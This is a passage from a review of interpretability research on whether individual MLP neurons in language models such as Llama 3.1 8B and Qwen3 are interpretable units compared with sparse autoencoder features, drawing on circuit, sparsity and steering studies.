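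Part of that evidence was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019 in the image classifier InceptionV1. A feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature in an unused combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no published circuit that stores and recovers a feature this way.

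InceptionV1's last layer also had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. A shortage of neurons can't explain the original mixtures if they disappear without extra neurons. Smaller versions of the network had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger version had several for particular kinds of car. This resembles feature splitting in SAEs, except that it happens in the model.

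These are good reasons to doubt superposition in InceptionV1, but a language model has far more to represent than an image classifier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats superposition in large language models as an open hypothesis. Neurons can respond to several unrelated features even in a network with enough neurons for every feature, and SAE-like methods can find interpretable features whether or not there is superposition. Such neurons and the success of SAEs are therefore both weak evidence for superposition.

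### The 90% estimate

For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. About 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues scored the median neuron in a one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The two results aren't directly comparable because the models and methods differed.

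The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on the minimum activation included. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Often when it seemed to be doing an unrelated job, it was detecting that "boat" came next. The analysis tool missed this because it used only earlier text. Cammarata presents the figure as a rough guide and says it matters more why things share a neuron.

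Cammarata's usual reason is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually extends what it detects to something closely related. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, but "iy" and "do it yourself" have no meaning in common, so this neuron is a poor candidate for a unit of meaning. The explanation is hard to refute by looking only at a finished model, because a chain of associations can connect almost any two texts. Following neurons during training, as Cammarata has begun to do, is a better test of it.

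### Small circuits of neurons

Even if each neuron is interpretable, an explanation is of little use if it needs hundreds of thousands of them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a study from January, measured how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", for instance, the model should prefer "does" to "do". They kept the neurons in a small circuit and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average. If $m$ is the difference between the logits for the right and wrong verb forms, the circuit's faithfulness is

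$$F = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

where $m_{\text{none}}$ is the difference when all the neurons are at their averages. With invented values of 4 for the full model, 0.5 for none and 3.8 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 3.3/3.5, or 0.94. About 200 neurons were enough for a value close to 1. Removing just those neurons had almost the same effect as removing all of them.

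Circuits made of SAE latents were about as small as circuits made of neurons. Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they were based on the MLP's output, which mixes the contributions of different neurons. Using the activations $a_j$ instead made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method for choosing neurons closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

The team then asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, including groups for Texas and for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of a single neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. The other 234 neurons also contributed, so the readable groups are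 only part of the circuit.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B without choosing tasks beforehand. One group of six neurons promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". Without these neurons, the model continued "Diagnostic services play an" with "crucial" instead of "essential". When the team kept only these six neurons and four others that matter for many kinds of prompt, out of 86,016 in the same layers, most predictions after "an" hardly changed.

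But groups of up to 128 neurons could account for at least one layer's contribution on only 10.3% of new prompts, and for at least 12 layers' contributions on 3.3%. The other predictions may depend on computations spread over many neurons, or the method may have missed some groups.

### One neuron in different contexts

In November, Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire published a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each MLP layer into many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%.

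To find out what a neuron does, they traced which earlier neurons drove it in each context and which later ones used its output, then grouped these circuits into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. An exception was a neuron for Colorado, which had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

A neuron with two modes can still be useful because later neurons take the whole state as input. Suppose, as a simplification, that the neuron adds 2 units for either tornadoes or Colorado, and that other neurons add 2 units for weather when the text is about storms. A later neuron that needs a total above 3 will respond to tornadoes but not to Colorado. The first neuron's effect then depends on which other neurons are active, as with the GPT-2 latent for "Tuesday".

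Tigges and colleagues also use random directions as a baseline. This control is important because SAE latents from models with random weights can score well on interpretability. If random mixtures of neurons had as few modes as individual neurons, the individual neurons would not be special.

AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, which the team tested in three ways.

| Use of the description | Result |
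|---|---|
| Predict whether the neuron will fire in a passage | 95% accuracy when the alternative is random text |
| Simulate the neuron's strong activations, token by token | undoes 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron |
| Write text that activates the neuron | stronger activation than anywhere in 10 billion tokens of text |

The first test is fairly easy, because a random passage is unlikely to resemble the ones that activate the neuron. Telling passages about Colorado from passages about Utah would be harder. The second test is more demanding but covers only strong activations, which have most of the effect on the model's output. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated meanings.

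The 92.2% figure also makes the model look sparser than it is, because it leaves out a shared expert that processes every token (inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*). With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. inneratom-ai also tested 23 open models to find how many neurons each needs per token to keep the increase in loss to 2.9%.

| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
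|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number needed rose twentyfold. The largest model, which has 62 layers, needs about 4,600 neurons per layer. The Gemma 3 SAEs in Bolik and colleagues' experiments averaged 60 to 150 active latents, though they did not have to meet the same limit on loss.

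These counts are compatible with the 200 neurons for verb agreement. That circuit only had to choose between two verb forms, with the other neurons held at their average values, whereas here the model had to predict ordinary text with the other neurons set to zero.

Ordinary text may also be an easy case. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests testing the Goodfire results on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt.

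### What a neuron adds to the state

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) study neurons through the vector $w_j$, whereas descriptions of neurons usually start from the text that activates them. A neuron can only add or subtract this one vector, however varied its inputs are. Shone and Dunlap interpret the vectors with the J-lens, which shows the words that a direction generally makes the model more likely to say.

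In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neuron 2760 in layer 28 promotes "John" both in a context about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. The neuron's inputs seem unrelated, but its output suggests that it has a single function.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to other layers across most of the network. That would make it easier to follow a word's meaning from layer to layer than with SAEs, which usually have a separate dictionary for each layer. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact.

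The 1% figure doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, because it measures what neurons add rather than what activates them. The 1% figure may also depend on the lens. The J-lens has one vector for each token, so a hacking tool and an evangelist both called John can count as a single concept. The John neuron promotes the name without specifying who or what it refers to. An account of what "John" means in either text would have to include other parts of the state.

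The choice between neurons and learned features may matter less for steering a model. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, a task that depends more on the inputs.

### The case for learned features

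Neurons account for only part of the state at a token, because the embedding and the attention layers also contribute to it. When "pond" earlier in a sentence shows which kind of "bank" is meant, that information reaches the "bank" token through attention. A list of active neurons leaves it out unless some later neuron responds to it. An SAE trained on the residual stream can represent it directly.

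The residual stream is also much more crowded than the MLP layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, it has 4,096 dimensions, and each of the 32 layers has 14,336 neurons that add to it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If so, neurons could be the better unit for describing a computation, and learned features the better unit for describing the resulting state.

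*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) makes a stronger case for learned features. It argues that a neuron contributes to several features in ways that depend on context, so it has to be divided into simpler parts. The paper also describes a problem for circuits in general. Even perfect features have to affect each other through the crowded residual stream, so the weights can contain apparent connections that the model never uses. Clean neurons would have the same problem.

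In the most direct comparison, which tested verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B on four simple sentence patterns, neurons and SAE latents roughly tied. Cammarata's estimate and Tigges and colleagues' description tests come from two different Qwen models. They show that neurons are more readable than researchers had assumed, but they don't show that neurons are more readable than SAE latents.

### What would change for token meaning

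Replacing latents with neurons would remove some of the problems with signatures. Everyone studying the same model would have the same list of units, with no dictionary size to choose and no reconstruction error. Researchers could also measure how much adding "yellow" changes each neuron's activation at "shovel", without an SAE's thresholds switching latents off.

However, a neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero, so someone would have to choose a cutoff for counting it as active. The cutoff would determine whether the *Titanic* neuron belongs in the signature of a sentence about steam engines. The signature would also have to include the sign of each activation, and it could contain thousands of neurons in every layer.

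An account of meaning based on neurons would still mix meaning with other things. For example, "essential" and "crucial" mean much the same after "play an", but six neurons largely determine which one the model prefers. Grindrod's objection to latents would also apply to neurons, because a neuron for Colorado is no more a basic part of other meanings than a latent for air conditioning systems is.

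The word-sense test would be a good way to compare neurons with learned features. The strongest latents in Gemma 2 2B did little better than chance on it, and running the same sentence pairs with neurons would show whether neurons do any better.
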